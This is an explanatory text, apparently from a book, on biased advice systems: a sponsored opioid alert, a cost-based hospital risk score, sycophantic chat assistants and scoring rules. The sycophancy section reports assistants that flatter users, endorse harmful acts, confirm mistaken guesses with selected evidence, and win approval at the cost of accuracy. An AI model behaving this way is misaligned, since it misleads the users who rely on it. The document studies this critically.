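For the plan, doctors could choose from an alphabetical menu of ten entries. One entry was for opioids, including extended-release ones, and others included biofeedback, physical therapy and surgery. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, stresses that the menu also offered non-opioid treatments and that the companies had consulted published research.

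The menu was still misleading because it presented extended-release opioids as equal to treatments that doctors should try first. In guidelines published four months before the launch, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to prefer non-opioid treatments for chronic pain and, when starting opioids, to begin with immediate-release ones. Staff at both companies read the guidelines and left the recommendations out. The alert could therefore suggest extended-release opioids for someone with moderate pain who had never taken an opioid.

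### Whether the alert increased prescribing

The alert ran from July 2016 to the spring of 2019 and appeared more than 230 million times. In its first five months, it reached 97,000 clinicians during 21 million visits. Practice Fusion admitted that clinicians who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. In the charges, prosecutors inferred from this difference that the alert had caused tens of thousands of extra prescriptions.

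The comparison can't establish that number. Two of the three prompts appeared only for patients with repeated or chronic pain, so doctors who treated many such patients probably saw the alert more often and would have prescribed more opioids anyway. Suppose 30% of the doctors who received the alert regularly treated chronic pain, compared with 10% of those who didn't receive it. If doctors who regularly treated chronic pain each wrote 40 extended-release prescriptions a year and all other doctors wrote two, those who received the alert would average 13.4 prescriptions and those who didn't would average 5.8, even if the alert had no effect.

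Practice Fusion also told Purdue in December 2016 that prescriptions had shifted from immediate-release to extended-release opioids since the alert began. This is somewhat better evidence that the alert changed prescribing, because the new guidelines should have moved doctors toward immediate-release opioids. But Practice Fusion was reporting to a client that had paid for this result. A Purdue marketing document mentions a test group and a control group of clinicians. Comparing them could have shown whether the alert changed prescribing if the companies had assigned clinicians at random, but prosecutors did not explain how the groups were formed.

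The companies' own public poster seems to point in the opposite direction, with the share of follow-up plans that included opioids falling from 33.1% to 20.2%. But the alert also led doctors to write thousands more plans each month. If the total rose by more than 64%, the number of plans that included opioids increased despite their smaller share. The percentages also reflect what doctors wrote in their plans, not what they prescribed.

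Prosecutors did not need to prove that the alert worked, because the offence was taking payment for recommending the drugs. Their evidence is much stronger on the alert's purpose than on its effect.

### A score that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a risk score used at a large academic hospital. Nobody had paid to bias the score. Hospitals used it to choose patients for care management programmes, which offer extra help from nurses and more appointments to people with complex needs. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its programme. It referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

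The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. It did this about equally well for the 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients in the study. At the median score, the following year's costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

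Yet Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, while white patients had 3.8. This is because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, child care, distrust of the health system and how doctors treat Black patients.

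Accurate predictions of cost can hide a difference in need. Suppose, for simplicity, that each chronic illness adds $1,800 to a patient's yearly costs, and that Black patients receive $1,800 less care a year than equally ill white patients.

1. A white patient and a Black patient each have three illnesses, but the Black patient costs $1,800 less.
2. Another Black patient has four illnesses and costs as much as the white patient with three.
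3. An algorithm that predicts costs perfectly gives the same score to the white patient with three illnesses and the Black patient with four.
4. The hospital treats the score as a measure of need and concludes that these two patients need help equally.

More data or a better statistical method would not fix this, since the score in the example already predicts cost without error and is well calibrated for cost in both groups. The count of illnesses may understate the problem, because people who get less care also have fewer chances to be diagnosed. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings confirmed that Black patients were less healthy than white patients with the same score.

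Predicting cost had some justification. The programme was partly meant to save money, insurers already record costs, and an actuarial society had judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted costs. But according to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management works mainly by preventing emergencies, and the patients with the highest total costs are not always those with the highest preventable costs.

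### Changing the target

To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed in the top 3%.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
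|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues stress how similar the algorithms are apart from the last column. The third column suggests they differ more than that, since the algorithm trained on illness captured 41% more of the chronic conditions than the one trained on total costs. Training on costs also worked against sick white patients whose care cost little.

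The study is best known for finding that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers simulated this by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. Because the simulation relied on illnesses that no algorithm could have known in advance, the 26.7% figure is a better guide to what a new target could achieve in practice.

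The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. At the same scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new target that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. This first test of the revised formula did not measure whether patients received better care.

### How far doctors corrected the score

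Doctors could in principle have corrected the score when they decided whom to enrol. Obermeyer and colleagues compared actual enrolments, which made up 1.3% of the sample, with simulated groups of the same size.

| How patients were chosen | Black patients | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
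| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Worst predicted health, ignoring the original score | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but even that may overstate the correction. The share of Black patients among those enrolled was 0.9 percentage points higher than random selection would have produced. That is about a tenth of the gap between the random share and 26.9%, and by the researchers' test the difference could easily be due to chance. Enrolled patients also had no more chronic conditions than patients drawn at random from those with similar scores.

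We can't attribute all of this to doctors deferring to the score, because enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as which practice a patient attended and whether she had been continuously insured. Doctors may also have chosen the patients they expected to benefit most, who aren't necessarily the ones with the most illnesses.

### How the two faults came to light

Obermeyer and colleagues could see what the algorithm was trained to predict and check it against medical records. Outsiders rarely get such access to commercial software, but anyone who knew that the score predicted cost could have asked whether cost was a fair measure of need. The manufacturer confirmed the problem when the researchers contacted it, and began working with them on a solution.

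Practice Fusion hid its objective. According to its settlement agreement with the Department of Justice, it did not tell the government about the arrangement even after receiving a formal demand for documents about Purdue. A Purdue lawyer considered pausing the alert in December 2016, but it kept running for more than two years.

Practice Fusion agreed in January 2020 to pay $145 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The payment also settled claims about 13 other sponsored alerts, which remain allegations, and about how the company had obtained certification for its software. Practice Fusion then needed an independent organisation's approval before using any sponsored alert.

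Purdue pleaded guilty that November to charges that included two kickback conspiracies (Department of Justice, 2026). In April 2026, a judge sentenced the company to $5.5 billion in fines and penalties, which cleared the way for it to dissolve (Insurance Journal, *Purdue Pharma Receives $5.5B Sentence, Paving Way for Opioid Settlement*, 2026). The sum does not measure the harm from the alert, because Purdue had also paid doctors through a speaker programme and misled the Drug Enforcement Administration (The Washington Times, 2026).

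The risk score led researchers to develop better audits. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) proposes checking whether a model's target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) uses the cost data to test a method for choosing between targets, though such a method can only consider recorded outcomes. The paper reports that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to find the least biased target.

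*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) returns to the same case to study which inputs an algorithm should use. Extra inputs can do harm when the target is wrong. For instance, a patient's distance from the nearest clinic may help predict her costs because people who live far away get less care. Adding it could improve the cost predictions but worsen the ranking of patients by need.

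### What a doctor could have noticed

A doctor who knew the guidelines could have seen that Practice Fusion's menu was poor. But she would have had no reason to conclude that an opioid maker had helped write it, because the alert carried no brand and its first prompt, to record a patient's pain, looked like ordinary good practice. She also could not have seen the alert's effect in her own prescriptions. Even 100,000 extra prescriptions would be only about one for each of the 97,000 clinicians who saw the alert in its first five months, and each could have seemed reasonable for that patient.

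A doctor using the risk score might have met a very sick patient whose score was surprisingly low, but one such case looks like a random error. To find the pattern, she would have had to compare many Black and white patients with the same score, and the hospital did not refer patients below the 55th percentile to her. If she had checked the score against her patients' later costs, she would have found it accurate. The clinicians who followed Jabbour's biased pneumonia model at least had an X-ray that could show the model was wrong.

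The hospital was better placed than any of its doctors to detect the bias, because it held the scores, diagnoses and race of all its patients and could have compared how ill patients of different races were at the same score. Patient records alone would not have been enough to audit Practice Fusion's alert. Someone would have had to switch it off for a random group of doctors and compare their prescriptions with those of doctors who still saw it.

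## Chat assistants trained to please their users

Like the hospital risk score, which accurately predicted the wrong thing, many chat assistants have the wrong target, because companies train them partly on whether users like their answers. Most people like to hear that they are right, so an assistant can learn *sycophancy*, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are mistaken. An assistant can learn this without anyone paying for it, whereas researchers ordered the sales pitches in the book experiments.

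Sycophantic errors lean towards what each user already believes, so they can cancel out when an auditor averages over users. Suppose a film lasts 110 minutes, but one viewer tells an assistant that it lasts 90 and another says 130. If the assistant agrees with both, its average error is zero, although each answer is off by 20 minutes. To detect the bias, an auditor would have to compare each answer with what the user said first.

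### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

Suppose users are right about 70% of the claims they make to an assistant. They give a thumbs-up to 90% of the answers that agree with them, but to only 50% of those that correct them. An assistant that always agrees earns a thumbs-up 90% of the time. An assistant that is always accurate agrees with 70% of the claims, corrects the other 30%, and earns a thumbs-up 78% of the time. Training on these ratings alone would favour the assistant that always agrees, even though it is wrong about 30% of the claims.

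Companies train chat assistants on more than ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scores a model's answers with several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the model's behavior depends on how much weight each signal gets.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Because the changes were released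 together, OpenAI's account can't establish how much of the problem came from the ratings.

Before its release, the update looked good in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. The user trial was unlikely to expose the fault because it measured ratings, preferences and usage, and a model that had learned to win approval would do well on all three.

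On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the withdrawal, says it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This change would help only if users eventually found out which answers had misled them.

### How often models take the user's side

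In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave three sets of messages to 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama 3. They counted how often the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

| Messages | Number | Endorsed by models | Endorsed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for everyday advice | 3,027 | about 87% | 39% |
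| Forum posts about disputes where readers had blamed the writer | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
| Statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal acts | 6,560 | 47% | not given |

The researchers summarise this as models endorsing users 49% more often than humans do. They seem to mean percentage points, since 49 is roughly the average of their figures for the three sets (48, 51 and 47). The 87% in the table is based on this reading, and is the human rate of 39% plus 48 points.

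These rates exclude replies that took no explicit position. A typical model took a position on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice, so the 87% applies to less than a third of its answers. The human rate for the forum posts is zero because the researchers picked posts whose writers the forum had blamed. Even so, a model is a poor substitute for a frank friend if it says the writer did nothing wrong in half of these disputes.

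### What agreement does to people in a dispute

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, each participant imagined being in one of four disputes, in the role of the person forum readers had blamed. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI. In the third, 800 participants each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to endorse or to disapprove of what the participant had done.

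The table gives the difference that endorsement made compared with criticism, in points on scales that run up to 7.

| | Imagined dispute, varied tone | Imagined dispute, varied source | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
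| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Three-quarters of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had read an endorsement.

Neither a warm tone nor the supposed source of the replies, human or AI, changed the effect on participants' judgments, although participants trusted the AI less and rated its replies lower. Participants who considered the adviser objective were swayed more, and many described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

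The experiments had no neutral condition, so the differences combine the effects of endorsement and criticism. The researchers had tried neutral replies and found that people often took them as approval. Nobody had judged who was at fault in the real conflicts discussed in the live chats, so some participants may have been right to feel more sure of themselves, and some may not have owed an apology.

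In three experiments with 3,285 people, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found that a short chat with a sycophantic model made participants more extreme and more certain in their political views, while a chat with a disagreeable model made them less so. The sycophantic models also led people to rate their own intelligence and empathy higher relative to the average person's. Participants preferred these models and considered them unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

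Rathje and colleagues concluded that the models' one-sided facts changed people's views, while the validation made the conversations enjoyable. If that is right, a company could remove the validation and still leave users with more extreme opinions.

### Obvious flattery and quiet agreement

People sometimes rely less on an assistant that agrees too readily. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half had ordinary ChatGPT and half had a version told to agree with whatever they said. For each question, participants answered, consulted the chatbot and then gave a final answer, though they could skip the chatbot after the first question. Of the 50 people given ordinary ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed it on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 given the agreeable version.

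Even 29 may overstate how many participants relied on the agreeable version of the chatbot. It repeated each participant's own answer, so anyone who consulted it and then kept their first answer counted as following it. Sixteen of the 29 never learned the correct answers, and 15 of those 16 called the chatbot unreliable or inaccurate.

Carro concludes that sycophancy lowers trust whether or not people can check the answers. Her questionnaire supports this only in part, since stated trust fell significantly among participants who saw the correct answers but not among the others. She also excluded 41% of the original participants, including some whose sycophantic chatbot gave accurate answers instead of agreeing with them. She acknowledges that the chatbot's agreement was highly exaggerated.

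Subtler agreement can raise trust. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) reports an experiment with 224 people in which a model was either complimentary or neutral, and either adapted to the user's opinion or did not. Agreement made the complimentary model seem less authentic and lowered trust in it, but raised trust in the neutral one. Subtlety may explain why Carro's participants lost trust while Cheng's gained it. Carro's chatbot agreed blatantly about facts, whereas Cheng's discussed matters where people have no correct answer to compare its replies with.

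People can recognise sycophancy when researchers ask them to rate it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than restrained ones. People find it harder to notice sycophancy unprompted. According to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), ChatGPT users watched for flattering words, so they would miss agreement expressed in a neutral tone.

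Recognising sycophancy may not put people off. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), most participants given a choice of response styles preferred the sycophantic one. They chose it because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) suggests that companies still have a reason to tolerate some sycophancy. The study compared an assistant's default version with two more sycophantic versions and an objective one. The default version was already substantially sycophantic on the researchers' benchmarks. Users gave it an average of 4.41 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust, compared with 3.76 and 3.73 for the objective version. Users became less confident in their opinion in 3.6% of discussions with the default version and 13.9% with the objective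 one, presumably with good reason in some cases.

### How much an agreement is worth

Someone who asks for a second opinion should become more confident after an agreement only if the adviser agrees more often with people who are right than with people who are wrong. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in terms of odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if right / chance of agreement if wrong)

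Suppose an assistant agrees with users 90% of the time whether they are right or wrong. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so a user who was 50% sure should remain 50% sure after it agrees with her. If she mistakes the assistant for an independent adviser who is right 80% of the time, she uses a ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4 instead. One agreement then raises her confidence from 50% to 80% (odds of 4 to 1), and three raise it to 98.5% (64 to 1).

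Real assistants probably fall between these extremes. The middle column below is for an assistant that agrees with 95% of correct claims and 80% of wrong ones.

| Agreements in a row | Independent adviser, right 80% of the time | Agrees 95% if right, 80% if wrong | Agrees 90% either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 54% | 50% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 59% | 50% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 63% | 50% |

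Disagreement from the assistant in the middle column is much more informative than agreement. The assistant contradicts 20% of wrong claims but only 5% of correct ones, so a single disagreement should lower a user's confidence in a claim from 50% to 20%. Users who discount everything a sycophantic assistant tells them would lose this information, which is the most useful part of its feedback. Rathje and colleagues' participants seem to have distrusted the wrong responses, since they saw bias in the models that disagreed with them.

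The table also counts each agreement as separate evidence. Someone who asks the same assistant the same question three times learns less than the table indicates, even if the assistant is honest.

### Agreement through selected evidence

An assistant can reinforce a user's belief by supplying examples that fit the hypothesis she has stated, even if it doesn't tell her she is right. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) show that such examples can mislead even a perfectly rational user if she believes they are a fair sample.

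Suppose 100 people think a bag is equally likely to hold mostly red or mostly blue marbles. Half guess red, half guess blue, and each tells an assistant their guess. The assistant then shows each person marbles as if drawn from the kind of bag they guessed. After a dozen marbles, nearly everyone is almost certain their guess was right, but 50 of the 100 are still wrong.

In symbols, let *d*₀ be what the user saw at first, *h* a hypothesis and *d*₁ the example the assistant supplies. Batista and Griffiths prove that

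average of *p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

where the average is over the guesses people might state and the examples they might then see. If people state each guess as often as they believe it, the assistant's examples appear with exactly the frequencies that a rational user expects. On average, such evidence does not move her beliefs. But each person sees only examples that fit her own guess, so if she keeps to it, her confidence in it grows. With a fair sample from the real bag, by contrast, people's beliefs would converge on the truth.

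The proof depends on people stating guesses in proportion to their beliefs. If all 100 people were 60% sure of red and therefore all said red, the assistant would show red marbles to everyone. The group would become more confident of red, whatever the bag contained.

### Looking for a rule with a chatbot

Batista and Griffiths tested the argument with 557 people, using a version of a classic puzzle by psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be correct, from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. For someone who guessed "increases by two", a confirming sequence might be 8-10-12 and a disconfirming one 2-8-14.

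| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list that fitted the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| No instruction except to praise and validate | 11.8% | not given |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the unmodified chatbot found the rule about a fifth as often as those who saw random sequences. They also became slightly more confident, while those who saw random sequences became much less confident. Confirming and contradicting sequences clearly differed in their effect on confidence, but the difference in how many people found the rule could be due to chance.

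About 16% of the people who saw random sequences dropped out without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming sequences. If people who were stuck were more likely to drop out, the 29.5% figure is somewhat too high, but this could hardly explain a fivefold gap.

Batista and Griffiths describe the unmodified chatbot's behaviour as sycophantic, but it might have offered sequences such as 8-10-12 even if nobody had stated a guess, since they are the obvious way to continue from 2-4-6. Testing this would require a condition in which an unmodified chatbot chooses sequences without seeing the guess. The researchers list several possible causes of the behaviour, including that the chatbot may tend to treat a guess as a request for supporting examples.

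Whatever the cause, checking facts could not have protected participants, because confirming sequences such as 8-10-12 did obey the true rule. The problem was that participants never saw sequences that would have contradicted their guesses.

### Why ordinary feedback fails

People have a reason to check advice when it conflicts with something they see or believe. An operator whose pump runs fast can see the level in the vat change, and a doctor who gets a surprising diagnosis can look at the X-ray again. A sycophantic answer agrees with what the user already thinks, so it doesn't give her this reason to check.

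One common measure of over-reliance also misses sycophancy. The studies of ear and tumour diagnosis counted cases in which a clinician gave up a correct answer after wrong advice. An assistant that always agrees never causes this, because it confirms whatever answer the user already has. A researcher who looked only for changed answers would therefore find no harm. To detect it, she would have to measure how many errors people would have corrected with better advice, and how confident they were in the errors they kept.

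The consequences can also be slow to appear and hard to interpret. Someone who decides not to apologise after talking to an assistant may lose a friend months later and conclude that the friend was as unreasonable as the assistant had implied.

### Whether users can learn to discount agreement

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested the simplest remedy, a label. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. One group saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first banner stated only that the chatbot was AI. The second warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being. The first banner had no detectable effect, although recent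 legislative proposals have focused on this kind of disclosure.

The two explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's integrity by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and its perceived objectivity by 0.11. Participants' belief that they were in the right fell by 0.08 and 0.09, but neither drop was statistically significant, and their willingness to repair the relationship barely changed. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot but do not reliably reduce its influence.

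For belief in being right, that contrast is small, because 0.09 is only slightly less than 0.11. The researchers had also decided in advance to call a warning ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations, and the two warnings' confidence intervals for this measure include improvements of 0.19 and 0.20. The evidence is clearer for willingness to repair, where the stronger warning did meet the standard for ineffectiveness.

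Any benefit is small compared with the original harm. Based on the confidence interval for Cheng and colleagues' live chats, endorsement raised people's belief that they were right by roughly 0.63 standard deviations compared with criticism. A reduction of 0.09 would undo about a seventh of that, and the largest reduction consistent with the data would undo about a third.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that participants may have accepted the warning in general but doubted that it applied to them, much as Cain's patients could not imagine a conflict of interest affecting their own doctor. The warnings also didn't change how understood and cared for people felt, and sycophancy may work through those feelings. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a chatbot that is sometimes impartial and sometimes picks whatever evidence most supports the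 user's view. Even an ideally rational user who knows this can become convinced of something false, presumably because some replies are impartial and she can't tell which, so she can't ignore them all.

Training users to ask better questions has had mixed results. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, asked 60 people to rank items for imaginary survival situations, first alone and then with GPT-4o. People who began with worse rankings got worse advice from the assistant, with about 0.26 more wrong items for each additional wrong item in their first ranking.

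Halfway through, everyone watched a video about AI that mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned general tips for writing prompts, while the other learned to leave out their own assumptions, ask for criticism and request evidence. After the second training, the assistant was much less likely to put a user's wrong items in the same positions as the user had. But it repeated just as many of those items, and final rankings did not improve significantly. The second group had also started with more mirroring, so some of the drop may have happened without the training.

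Koyuturk and colleagues point out that a model may repeat items a user has mentioned simply because they are already in the conversation, even if it has no tendency to please. Leaving an opinion out of the first message therefore helps only until the user reveals it in a later one. A user could instead argue opposite sides of a question in two separate conversations. If the assistant agrees both times, its agreement is weak evidence for either side.

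## Calibration and scoring rules when errors lean one way

Some recommenders and assistants attach a probability to their advice, such as an 80% chance that a buyer will be satisfied with a laptop. Auditors can compare these forecasts with what happened. *Calibration* means that the forecast probabilities match how often the outcomes occur, so about 80% of the products with an 80% forecast should satisfy their buyers. A *scoring rule* grades each forecast once the outcome is known. Both checks suit a system designed only to be accurate, but they can miss a lot when the system, or the company behind it, has another goal.

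### How scoring rules reward honesty

Let *q* be the forecast and *y* the outcome, which is 1 if the buyer is satisfied and 0 if not. The two best-known rules are:

Brier score = (*q* − *y*)²

log score = −ln(*q*) if the buyer is satisfied, −ln(1 − *q*) if not

In this form both rules measure loss, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% has a Brier score of 0.04 if the buyer is satisfied and 0.64 if not. The corresponding log scores are 0.22 and 1.61. The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does, and a wrong forecast of 100% gets an infinite log score.

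A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster who cares only about the score does best by reporting what she believes. Some rules that look reasonable are not proper. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a weather forecaster whose pay equals the probability she assigned to the weather that occurs. She believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. If she reports this honestly, she earns 0.54 on average (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). She would earn more, 0.70 on average, by claiming to be certain of sun.

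The Brier score avoids this. If a buyer will be satisfied with probability *p*, the average score of a forecast *q* is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The forecaster can't change *p*(1 − *p*), and (*q* − *p*)² is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Brier remarked that nobody could "game" his score, according to *Classifier Calibration* (2021).

### Splitting the Brier score

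Two forecasters can get the same Brier score for different reasons. To separate the reasons, statisticians collect all the items that received the same forecast *q* and find the share *o* that satisfied their buyers. The average score in that group is (*q* − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*), by the same algebra as above. Averaging over all the groups and rearranging gives

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

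*Uncertainty* is *ō*(1 − *ō*), where *ō* is the share of all items that satisfied their buyers. Someone who forecast *ō* for every item would get this score. *Resolution* is the average of (*o* − *ō*)², which is high when the forecasts separate good items from bad ones. *Calibration error* is the average of (*q* − *o*)². *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits this split to Murphy (1973). Bröcker (2008) extended it to other strictly proper scores and to outcomes with more than two possible values in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*.

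Suppose a shop sells four equally common kinds of item, which satisfy buyers with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Half of all buyers are satisfied, so uncertainty is 0.25. The table compares honest forecasts with three kinds of error, all of the same size.

| Forecasts | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.05 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
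| All 0.1 too high | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 too high or too low at random | 0.0425 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2075 |
| Sponsored items 0.1 too high, rivals 0.1 too low | 0.0425 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2075 |

*Recalibration* replaces each forecast with the share of buyers shown that forecast who were satisfied. If all forecasts are 0.1 too high, items with a forecast of 0.5 satisfy 40% of buyers, so an auditor relabels them 0.4 and recovers the unbiased forecasts. With random errors, a forecast of 0.5 might cover equal numbers of items that should be rated 0.4 and 0.6. Together these satisfy 50% of buyers, so recalibration doesn't change the forecast. Buyers can't use the forecast to distinguish the better items from the worse ones, and this loss of information lowers its resolution.

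The Brier score alone can't distinguish a constant shift from random errors, since both give 0.21. The split can, and so can a simpler comparison of the average forecast with the overall share of satisfied buyers, which *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) calls "calibration-in-large". The true share is 0.5, and the average forecast is 0.6 under the constant shift and 0.5 with random errors.

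### Sponsored items and their rivals

The last row of the table describes a selective shift. Half the items of each quality are sponsored, and the shop adds 0.1 to their forecasts and subtracts 0.1 from everyone else's. The pooled figures match those for random errors exactly, and the average forecast is also correct. The skew appears only when an auditor separates sponsored items from their rivals:

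| Forecast | All items: buyers satisfied | Sponsored items: buyers satisfied | Rivals: buyers satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | none at this forecast | 20% |
| 30% | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 70% | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| 90% | 80% | 80% | none at this forecast |

An auditor who saw only the pooled column would find forecasts that were accurate in the middle of the range and slightly too extreme at both ends, which looks like ordinary overconfidence. She might recommend moving the extreme forecasts toward the middle. That would leave the sponsors' main advantage in place, because a sponsored item that satisfies 40% of buyers would still get the same forecast as a rival that satisfies 60%.

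*Calibration within subgroups* requires forecasts to match outcomes in each group separately. Here the forecasts are off by 0.1 in both groups, in opposite directions. Once the auditor separates the groups, she can recalibrate the forecasts for each and bring the Brier score back to 0.20.

Shoppers don't have enough data to compare the forecast errors for sponsored items and rivals reliably. The average errors differ by 20 percentage points. With 100 purchases of each kind, the standard error of that difference is about six points, so an auditor would usually detect it. With ten of each, the standard error is 20 points, as large as the difference itself, and most people don't buy even that many laptops in a lifetime.

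The auditor must also know which groups to compare. If the shop favours products with a high profit margin and doesn't publish its margins, comparing products by sponsorship may reveal no bias. If she tries every grouping she can think of, about five in 100 harmless ones will look suspicious at the usual threshold for statistical significance. She also needs to test the right outcome, since the hospital risk score, for example, would have passed a subgroup test for cost.

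### Paying for high forecasts

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only in a forecaster with no other stake. Suppose a shop's forecaster loses its Brier score but earns *k* times the probability it states, because higher forecasts sell more. On average it loses

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*) − *kq*

This is smallest where the cost of exaggerating slightly more, 2(*q* − *p*), equals the extra payment, *k*. The forecaster therefore reports

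*q* = *p* + *k*/2

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. With *k* at 0.2, every forecast is 0.1 too high until it reaches 1, which is the constant shift in the table above. If the shop pays 0.2 for high forecasts of sponsored items and charges 0.2 for high forecasts of rivals, the result is the hidden skew.

Under the log score, exaggerating slightly more costs (*q* − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *q*)], so the forecaster reports the *q* for which

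*q* − *p* = *kq*(1 − *q*)

The size of this shift depends on the forecast. The table uses payments that make both rules turn a true 40% into 50%. (The values of *k* differ because the two scores have different units.)

| True probability | Report under the Brier score, *k* = 0.2 | Report under the log score, *k* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 7.9% |
| 20% | 30% | 28.1% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 70% | 68.6% |
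| 80% | 90% | 85.1% |
| 95% | 100% | 96.4% |

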